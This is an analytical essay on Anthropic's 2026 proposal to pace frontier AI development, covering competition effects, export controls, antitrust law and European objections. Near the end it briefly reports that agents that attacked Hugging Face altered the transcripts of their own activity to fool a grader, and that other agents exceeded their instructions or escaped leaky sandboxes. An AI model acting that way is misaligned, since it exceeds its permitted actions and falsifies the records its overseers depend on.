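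The same draft would have required rather little of the leading firms. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court. Safety advocates complained that a bipartisan bill already before Congress was stronger. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, a provision Anthropic promised to rewrite.

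A low threshold combined with a weak power to block is bad for competition, since many firms would have to do the paperwork while the most capable models went ahead much as before. The weak blocking power also fits what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry uses its influence to soften a rule, though a draft alone doesn't prove it. Amodei's November principles would instead let an agency block a model that lacked the required safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic lobbies for that version, the stricter duties will fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Whether they also fall on other firms will depend on the threshold in the next draft.

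### Support and resistance

The heads of several leading laboratories supported the September essay within hours. According to The Indian Express, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had been discussing it for weeks. OpenAI also committed to admitting independent evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei run four of the five laboratories that Epoch AI counts at the frontier of computing capacity, so a critic would expect them to like a rule that preserves each company's current position.

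Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the proposals. Freedom Bunker reports that he told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also dissented, according to Parekh. Meta has the money to comply with almost any safety rule, so compliance costs can't explain its objection. If Meta expects to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, a pact on pace would be less attractive because it would hold Meta behind them. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips to all the laboratories and would like to sell more to China. Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't make Amodei's wrong. The split is evidence against the idea that big technology companies want slowdown rules as a bloc.

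Critics also disagree about what Anthropic stands to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. Freedom Bunker reprints a post alleging instead that Anthropic missed its schedule and now wants competitors to wait while it catches up. These charges call for different evidence, because a leader gains from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace, while a company that is behind gains from one that slows only those ahead. Alberto adds in Amodei's favour that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about.

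Other opponents think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban would probably help the leading firms less than pacing would, because they would reach the limit first and then have to stop while their competitors caught up.

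### How the design decides who gains

The effect of a slowdown rule depends heavily on its design. Suppose the leaders gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, and the followers improve at the same pace but trail by four months, or about 4.7 points. With no rule, that gap stays the same.

If a rule made only the leaders halve their pace, they would gain 7 points a year while the followers still gained 14, and the followers would close the 4.7-point gap in about eight months. If everyone halved their pace, the gap would stay at 4.7 points, but the followers would need about eight months, rather than four, to reach the leaders' current level. That would give the leaders more time to sign up customers before a rival offers something as good.

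A ceiling works differently from a speed limit. If nobody may go beyond the leaders' present level, the followers reach it in four months and the lead disappears. But if the rule lets the leaders keep using their existing models and holds newcomers to a lower level, the lead lasts as long as the rule. A law based on Amodei's fifth principle could have this effect if it required safeguards for new models but not for existing models of the same capability. Legislators could avoid this by applying the requirements to both.

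The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index since January, so the table also shows the calculation for an 8-point gap.

| Design of the rule | Followers 4.7 points behind | Followers 8 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The gap takes 4 months to cross and never closes | The gap takes 7 months to cross and never closes |
| Only leaders halve their pace | Followers draw level in 8 months | Followers draw level in 14 months |
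| Everyone halves their pace | The gap takes 8 months to cross and never closes | The gap takes 14 months to cross and never closes |
| Ceiling for all at the leaders' level | Followers draw level in 4 months | Followers draw level in 7 months |
| Lower ceiling for newcomers only | Followers never draw level | Followers never draw level |

The illustration's main weakness is its assumption that the followers would keep their pace when the leaders slow down. Followers learn from the leaders, so they may slow down too. If half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders and the leaders halve their pace, the followers drop from 14 points a year to 10.5, and the 4.7-point gap takes 16 months to close instead of eight. If all of their progress depends on the leaders, the gap never closes. Nobody has a good measurement of this share, and it probably differs between a Chinese open-weight developer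 and Meta, for example. Closing the gap in index scores also may not close the gap in market share, because customers may stay with a supplier after a rival has matched it.

Amodei's waiting period doesn't exactly fit any of these designs. If every developer waits 60 days after each new frontier model before using it for research, each loses about the same time, and the gap in months between leaders and followers hardly changes. But the rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a follower whose model merely matched an existing one might not have to wait, which would help followers. A newcomer that did have to wait would have one disadvantage, because an incumbent could keep doing research with its own previous model, which is nearly as good.

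In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the delay. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants. They don't estimate which companies would gain, but a rule that slows the leaders so little can't do much to hurt them or help others catch up.

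### The pauses so far

Some companies slowed down in 2026 before any law required it, which offers a partial test of the effects of a slowdown. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that it could grow longer. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

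Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. A company that expected its rivals to race ahead had reason to choose the shorter period for itself, and the difference is a fair measure of how much less restraint Anthropic will accept alone than under a law.

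Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic kept releasing models too, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and its most powerful models to date on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

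This doesn't show whether Anthropic lost its position because of pacing. Given the launches of 9 November, the pause in general releases was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it. A six-week delay in pretraining can't affect what customers buy until the model would otherwise have come out, which is months away. Google must have begun work on its autumn models well before the September essay, so their timing is little evidence of whether Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Published rankings may also mislead, because unnamed people cited by Freedom Bunker say Anthropic and OpenAI are both holding back models far more capable than any they have released.

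A firm that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have no reason to delay its own models first, as Anthropic did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and described the setbacks as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though Anthropic has put no figure on the cost. But the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October prospectus, to guard against theft of its model weights (the trained parameters), so it might have delayed even without a campaign for pacing. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have liked the prospect of rules that would hold back competitors, and one morning's price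 is not enough to tell which.

### Chips and distillation

American legislation would not bind Chinese developers, so by itself it would resemble the case in which only the leaders slow down. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, or 7 to 14 points at the pace in the illustration. If only American companies halved their pace, Chinese developers would catch up in one to two years. To delay some dangerous level of AI by one year, the American companies would have to spend two years on one year's normal progress, and in that time they would lose even a twelve-month lead.

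Amodei therefore pairs pacing with measures to hold China back. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret training methods, and stricter measures against distillation (training on another model's outputs). His November essay supports three export-control proposals, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members of Congress were pressing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

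Critics say this half of the plan protects the leading companies. China's state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Hot Air, a conservative American blog, says the aim is to protect the American frontier companies and drive non-Western models out of the market.

Proponents reply that a secure lead allows caution, because American companies can take longer over each model if China can't quickly overtake them. Amodei also argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with Beijing, starting with narrow ones such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. He adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a coherent case for keeping a national lead, and it would be just as strong if a new American or European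 firm replaced Anthropic. But the policy would benefit today's leaders whether or not the case is right, because Chinese developers are among their closest rivals and by far the cheapest.

Customers have more to lose from tighter chip controls and limits on distillation than from the safety rules. Chinese open-weight models cost up to 30 times less to run, according to Freedom Bunker, and American companies have come to rely on them. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm can't profit from raising its rivals' costs if buyers have a cheap substitute. The controls and limits would make the Chinese models weaker or slower to improve, which would give the leading American firms more control over prices. This would happen even without an agreement on pacing, and Amodei supported the controls alongside pacing from the start.

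Limits on distillation could affect more firms than chip controls would. An export ban on China leaves European and American challengers free to buy chips, and might make chips easier for them to get if suppliers sold elsewhere what they could no longer ship to China. A limit on distillation could reach challengers in any country. The Indian Express describes Amodei's target as Chinese companies that cheaply copy frontier systems through "unauthorised distillation", and a law confined to them would leave other followers alone. A general ban on unauthorised distillation would cover those followers too. It would let the leading laboratories decide which competitors could learn from their models, because distillation is unauthorised when the model's owner hasn't agreed to it.

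## The request for an exemption from antitrust law

AI companies that agree with competitors to slow down may be breaking American antitrust law, though each is free to slow down on its own. Amodei wanted frontier companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, so his September plan came with a request for an exemption from that law, which he called a waiver. Critics took the request as evidence that the leading laboratories wanted a cartel.

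### Why a pact on pace is a legal problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, including price fixing, dividing up markets and agreeing to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without studying their effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

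Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing pact as a restriction on output. If restricting output were its only purpose, even a compelling safety justification probably wouldn't make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. Judges are often reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, so a court might at least assess a pacing pact under the rule of reason.

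Safety would be a weak defence even then. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and defendants can't argue that competition is itself harmful. Companies that believe their industry needs less competition have to persuade Congress to exempt it.

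A runaway AI model could hurt people who never bought it, but this doesn't set the laboratories' case apart from the engineers', because an unsafe bridge also kills people who had no part in choosing the engineer. The ruling leaves companies free to work together on safety in ways that don't suppress competition. It also makes Congress the proper place to argue for an agreement on the pace of development, so asking for an exemption is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

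### What Amodei and Altman said

Amodei wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated the laboratories' discussions or "at least" enabled them. To enable them, the government wouldn't need to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him.

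A waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover a resulting agreement. Other parts of the essay go further. Holland & Knight quotes a footnote that mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions", and lists three things Amodei thought companies might jointly limit: the computation used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets him as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on pace. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than a waiver for conversations.

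Two days after the essay, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane thought these talks needed no antitrust waiver. They appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Altman and Amodei could both be right about the law if Altman meant shared safety work and Amodei meant limits on pace.

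### Safety information and agreements on pace

Existing law leaves competitors a good deal of room to share technical safety information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law. In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, they said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by properly exchanging technical details of threats, such as the signatures of malicious software. They distinguished these details from commercially sensitive information about prices, output, costs and strategy. AI companies could make a similar case for sharing a newly found way to defeat a model's safeguards, or a report of agents escaping a test.

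The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in time are liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act generally doesn't protect partners who restrict each other's separate research. It could therefore cover a testing facility shared by AI labs, but probably not an agreement between them to do smaller training runs.

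Companies can also write common safety standards through a standard-setting body, with each deciding for itself whether to follow them. Established firms have abused this route. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, antitrust immunity. An AI safety standard could exclude open-weight models in a similar way if the makers of closed models controlled the vote.

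If a plan fits none of these routes, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

| What the companies want to do | Main existing route | Limit of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical threats and defences | 2014 cybersecurity statement | Binds neither courts nor private plaintiffs |
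| Run joint safety research or tests | National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Generally excludes limits on each partner's own research |
| Write common safety standards | Standard-setting body, partly covered by the same act | Limits damages for the body, but not for the companies taking part |
| Carry out another defined safety project | Justice Department business review letter | States the department's present intention only |
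| Agree on pace, capability or release dates | No reliable route | Probably needs an act of Congress |

The categories can overlap in practice. A laboratory that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability also reveals how far its own research has progressed, and a rival might adjust its release date in response. Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' analyses, advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit the information they exchange and keep making their own decisions.

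### How officials and experts responded

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He was suspicious of the combination, in which an exemption would let the leading firms stop racing one another and regulation could keep outsiders from taking advantage of the slowdown. His predecessor Lina Khan, who served under a Democratic president, also saw no need for special treatment, because existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products.

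Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, seemed open to clarifying the rules. He mentioned the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Neither man gave the laboratories permission to agree on the pace of AI development.

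David Sacks said Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down because they "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence." In the same post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it." That advice weakens his claim that they needed no permission, because two dominant competitors who followed it literally would be making the sort of agreement that Section 1 may forbid.

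Suspicion also came from the left. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but offers a way to structure safety talks. Some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a selection of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One respondent cited the engineers' case as a reason not to let agencies trade off competition against safety. Another pointed to a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption. These opinions are not a representative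 survey, but they suggest that opposition to a waiver extends beyond the laboratories' rivals and ideological opponents.

### The case for a narrow exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that a company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two developers. In one of its four scenarios, both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will carry on.

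Suppose two companies each assign invented scores of 4 to a joint slowdown, 3 to racing while the other slows, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing alone. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. Companies in this position might not need a pact, because public commitments that outsiders can verify might make each confident enough that the other will slow.

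If racing while the other company slows is worth 5 instead, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and talk alone won't change that. The companies would need an agreement with penalties, which a waiver for "safety conversations" might not cover. The argument for an exemption that covers agreements on pace is strongest where the commercial reward for breaking the pact is largest, which is also where the pact would suppress the most competition. Anthropic has chosen a much shorter waiting period for itself than Amodei wants in law, which suggests that the reward is significant.

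Legal uncertainty is a second argument for an exemption. Reassurance from Woodward or Ferguson wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing, and even a meritless case costs money. According to Mondaq, agencies can't create a statutory exemption by interpreting the law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that their proposal became part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would reduce the legal risk of warning a competitor without allowing companies to negotiate limits on the pace of AI development.

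Congress could go further while keeping control by modelling an exemption for pacing on the Defense Production Act. The act already lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and it gives those who follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Congress could also forbid signatories from pressuring companies that stay out.

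Such an exemption would allow companies to cooperate but not require them to. Meta, whose chief executive rejected the plan, could refuse to join and use the time to catch up. Amodei seems to accept this weakness. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that the "most effective method of pacing is via regulation". Regulation would also apply to unwilling companies.

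### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after the essay. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

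The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that OpenAI's decision to proceed without one shows intent. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety, but think each company should answer for its own conduct.

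Acting in public does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the Supreme Court found it sufficient that film distributors knew a plan depended on joint action and went along with it. The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing what the executives agreed to. Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" contains no limit, date or penalty, and Lehane's description of the talks as safety cooperation suggests a lawful arrangement. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The companies' product launches that autumn also suggest that they were not following a pact, though Section 1 can prohibit an agreement even if its members later break it.

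The waiver request is also poor evidence of guilt. Companies have a right to ask the government to change the law, and a company that wanted a secret cartel would be unlikely to announce in an essay that it needed permission.

To collect damages, subscribers would have to show that a slowdown had already cost them something, which is hard to do six days after an essay. To get an injunction, they would need to show only a threatened loss. The damages could still be large if a later slowdown gave them better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month and a pact made the service worth $1 a month less to them. They would lose $120 million over a year, and triple damages would be $360 million. Allegations alone don't prove that there was a pact or a loss. The first serious test of a case like this usually comes when the defendants ask the judge to dismiss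 it.

### The same pact under European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU's internal market and may affect trade between member states. It applies to foreign companies that carry out such an agreement in the EU. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pact to slow the improvement of AI models closely fits the words "technical development".

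The European Commission, which enforces the article, has already punished a cartel of this kind. In 2021 it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had not fixed prices, but the Commission still fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

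European law gives the laboratories a defence that the American engineers lacked. Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and the agreement doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In 1999 the Commission used an earlier version of this rule to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. The manufacturers accounted for more than 90% of European sales, but the Commission accepted that lower electricity bills and less pollution justified the agreement.

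An AI pact that set a minimum safety standard would resemble the washing-machine makers' agreement to stop selling their worst machines. One that capped capability would be closer to the carmakers' cartel, whose members had agreed not to make their products better than the law required. The companies would also have to show that a cap was indispensable, which would be difficult if each could slow down alone or governments could legislate. And since the pact would cover most of the world's leading laboratories, they might have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

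### If the laboratories get no exemption

A pact among the leaders that slowed only its members would not by itself entrench them, because other developers could catch up, as the followers do in the earlier illustration. The main harm would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models. Entrenchment becomes more likely if the members can also hold back companies that didn't sign. Google, for example, rents computing power to other developers and could make signing the pact a condition of access. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, also saw a danger in who would set the terms, and called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

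Without an exemption, such a pact is legally risky, but the laboratories can still jointly ask Congress for a law with similar effects. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors from lobbying together for laws that would hurt their rivals. The railroads in that case had campaigned against truckers and helped to defeat a Pennsylvania bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truck weight limits from the 1930s that Stigler studied show the same kind of rivalry.

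In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies coordinate with one another, but by November he described the same step as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI. A government could impose each of his five legislative principles on every company separately, without an agreement among competitors.

The November plan also addresses one charge of regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had criticized Amodei for wanting audits, which are a fixed cost, without mentioning product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. According to InfoCom, the November plan would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. Large companies therefore couldn't avoid this cost by paying for an audit.

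A public rule has advantages over a private pact because challengers can testify against a bill, legislators can exempt small firms, and courts can review what an agency does. But a public rule also binds challengers, who could ignore a pact they hadn't signed. Refusing the exemption could therefore leave them worse off if Congress responded by limiting how fast any company may advance toward the frontier. The risk of capture would then depend on who writes the thresholds and approval procedures, and antitrust law gives challengers little help with that.

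## The European objections

European developers have little influence in Congress, which would write any American law on pacing. They compete with the American laboratories for customers, and many European companies depend on those laboratories' models. The Reuters article *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) collected reactions to Amodei's plan on 18 September, six days after his first essay. The last column of the table is mostly an inference from each speaker's business or office.

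| Who objected | What they said | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, French developer | Some incumbents want regulation "designed to favour them over competitors" | Competes with the American laboratories |
| Roland Lescure, French finance minister | The leaders want those behind to slow down "so they can stay in first place" | His government backs Mistral |
| Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company | "I think this is totally self-serving" | Gains if Europeans grow wary of American suppliers |
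| Kristian Kersting, professor of AI in Darmstadt | The plan amounts to "regulatory capture" | No obvious commercial stake |
| Ben Brooks, policy head at Black Forest Labs, a German start-up | "Arbitrary thresholds will chill open innovation at or near the frontier" | Develops models that thresholds might cover |
| Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association | The debate is "irrelevant" to European firms, which must first catch up | Represents AI companies |
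| Germany's digital ministry | Stopping AI development is unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty | Wants less reliance on foreign technology |
| Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face | "It's not time to slow down but to accelerate" | Hosts other developers' models |

Others objected in October. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told the radio station France Inter that the main risk is two or three companies controlling a technology that could produce much of the world's economic growth. He added that some large companies may have reason to stress the dangers of AI because doing so favours conditions that limit competition, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who now has his own company, AMI Labs, called Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun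 has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

### The charge of self-interest

Mistral, Lescure and Auphan all base their objections on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic would gain if every developer had to slow down equally, but that gain does not affect whether the danger is real, as with the bootleggers in Yandle's account.

Mistral hardly disputed the danger in its statement. It said the risks had already been clear for months, which is an objection to the timing of the Americans' warning. Mensch did address the danger in October, arguing that agents had recently gone beyond their instructions because of faults in design and supervision, and that AI is still software running on physical machines that its operators can disconnect. LeCun similarly blamed leaky sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test their models), according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s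 completely deluded’*. These arguments deserve more weight than the charge of self-interest because they would count against a slowdown even if Amodei had nothing to gain from it.

These objections don't remove the case for regulation. An operator can disconnect a system only after noticing that something is wrong, and The American Conservative reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July altered the transcripts of their own activity to fool the automated grader. If poor design and supervision caused such incidents, outsiders have good reason to inspect how laboratories contain their models. They have less reason to support limiting the pace of development, unless the laboratories supervised their agents badly because they were in a hurry.

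Lescure also assumes that a slowdown would bind the firms behind the leaders. In his September essay, Amodei asked for regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies", which would leave Mistral free to catch up while its American rivals slowed down. The Brussels Times' opinion article calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap", and argues that one that also bound China would freeze the race with the Americans ahead. Lescure's description therefore fits a worldwide agreement better than a purely American law. An American law could still affect Mistral if it covered every model sold in the United States, including those that foreign companies trained abroad.

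Most of the European objections also serve a commercial interest, though that alone does not discredit them. In its policy paper, Mistral AI asks governments to drive demand for homegrown AI and to simplify Europe's digital rules. The French government has lobbied EU policymakers to help the company succeed, according to The Japan Times' *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ sets sights on tech giants in U.S* (2024).

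### Who would define the danger

Kersting's objection applies whatever the companies' motives are. He told Reuters that if a few large companies decide for themselves what counts as dangerous, select the inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law, "that is no longer genuine regulation". His term "regulatory capture" doesn't quite fit, because a voluntary pact has no regulator to capture, but he is right about the incentives. A company that chooses its own inspector can choose a lenient one, and an inspector who hopes to keep the contract has a reason not to be too strict. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture would risk a large sum by displeasing Anthropic, though the payment isn't evidence that it will be lenient.

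Amodei answers that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. His November principles address part of the objection, since a government agency would set the capability levels and outside testers would need a licence. But the agency would still depend on the laboratories for much of its information about their models.

Delangue rejected the slowdown in the September plan but endorsed its "independent evaluators" inside AI companies. His company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July attack, so he opposes a slowdown knowing what badly supervised agents do. A government could follow him by requiring inspection without limiting the pace of development, which would not require a pact among competitors.

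Even with independent inspection, somebody would have to decide what the inspectors should look for. Alliancy's *La course mondiale à l’IA défie les tentatives de régulation* asks who decides that a model has become too capable, by what test, and who oversees the evaluator. The French magazine compares the task to building a speedometer while the car is already moving. President Emmanuel Macron gave one answer at the UN General Assembly in September when he said that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" rather than depend on a few private companies, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Like Kersting, he distrusts companies that oversee themselves, but he wants the oversight to be public.

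### Thresholds and open models

Brooks objected to using arbitrary thresholds to enforce a gap between large laboratories and new entrants. The worry is strongest for open-weight models. After release, a company can add safeguards to a model it keeps on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can do neither to copies of published weights that other people have downloaded. A law requiring developers above a threshold to be able to withdraw their models would therefore in effect ban open-weight models above that threshold, even if legislators did not intend this.

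It is fair to call the threshold "arbitrary" if it measures computation alone, as the one in Anthropic's draft bill did, because computation is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. A threshold based on tested capabilities would be less arbitrary, but developers would have to trust the tests. Brooks's company is best known for image generators, which usually take much less computation than the largest language models, so a compute threshold might never apply to it.

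Supporters of limits can reply that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 16 September that models now in development will allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible", and that adversaries will soon have them. If she is right, a developer who published such a model would immediately give it to those adversaries. Brooks's objection is therefore weaker for a model that testers have found capable of serious damage than for one that merely took a lot of computation to train.

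Alliancy applies the fixed-cost argument to Europe's own rules. It warns that Brussels could protect established firms, because large American companies can afford audits and documentation more easily than a European company that is still trying to grow.

### Catching up first

Abbou wants Europe to close the technological gap before it worries about pacing. Mensch's reply to Amodei was "Don't pace". TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* interprets this as a similar argument, that a company that is behind would be giving up the contest if it slowed down now.

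This is a reasonable argument against binding European developers, since a rule that held back Mistral would do little about the danger from more capable models built elsewhere. But it is a poor argument against slowing the American laboratories, because Europe could catch up more easily if they moved more slowly. The German digital ministry rejected a halt to AI development, but Amodei had not proposed one.

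Abbou is also wrong that the debate is irrelevant to European firms. A European bank needs protection from an American or Chinese model that can break into its systems, whether or not Europe has built an equally capable one.

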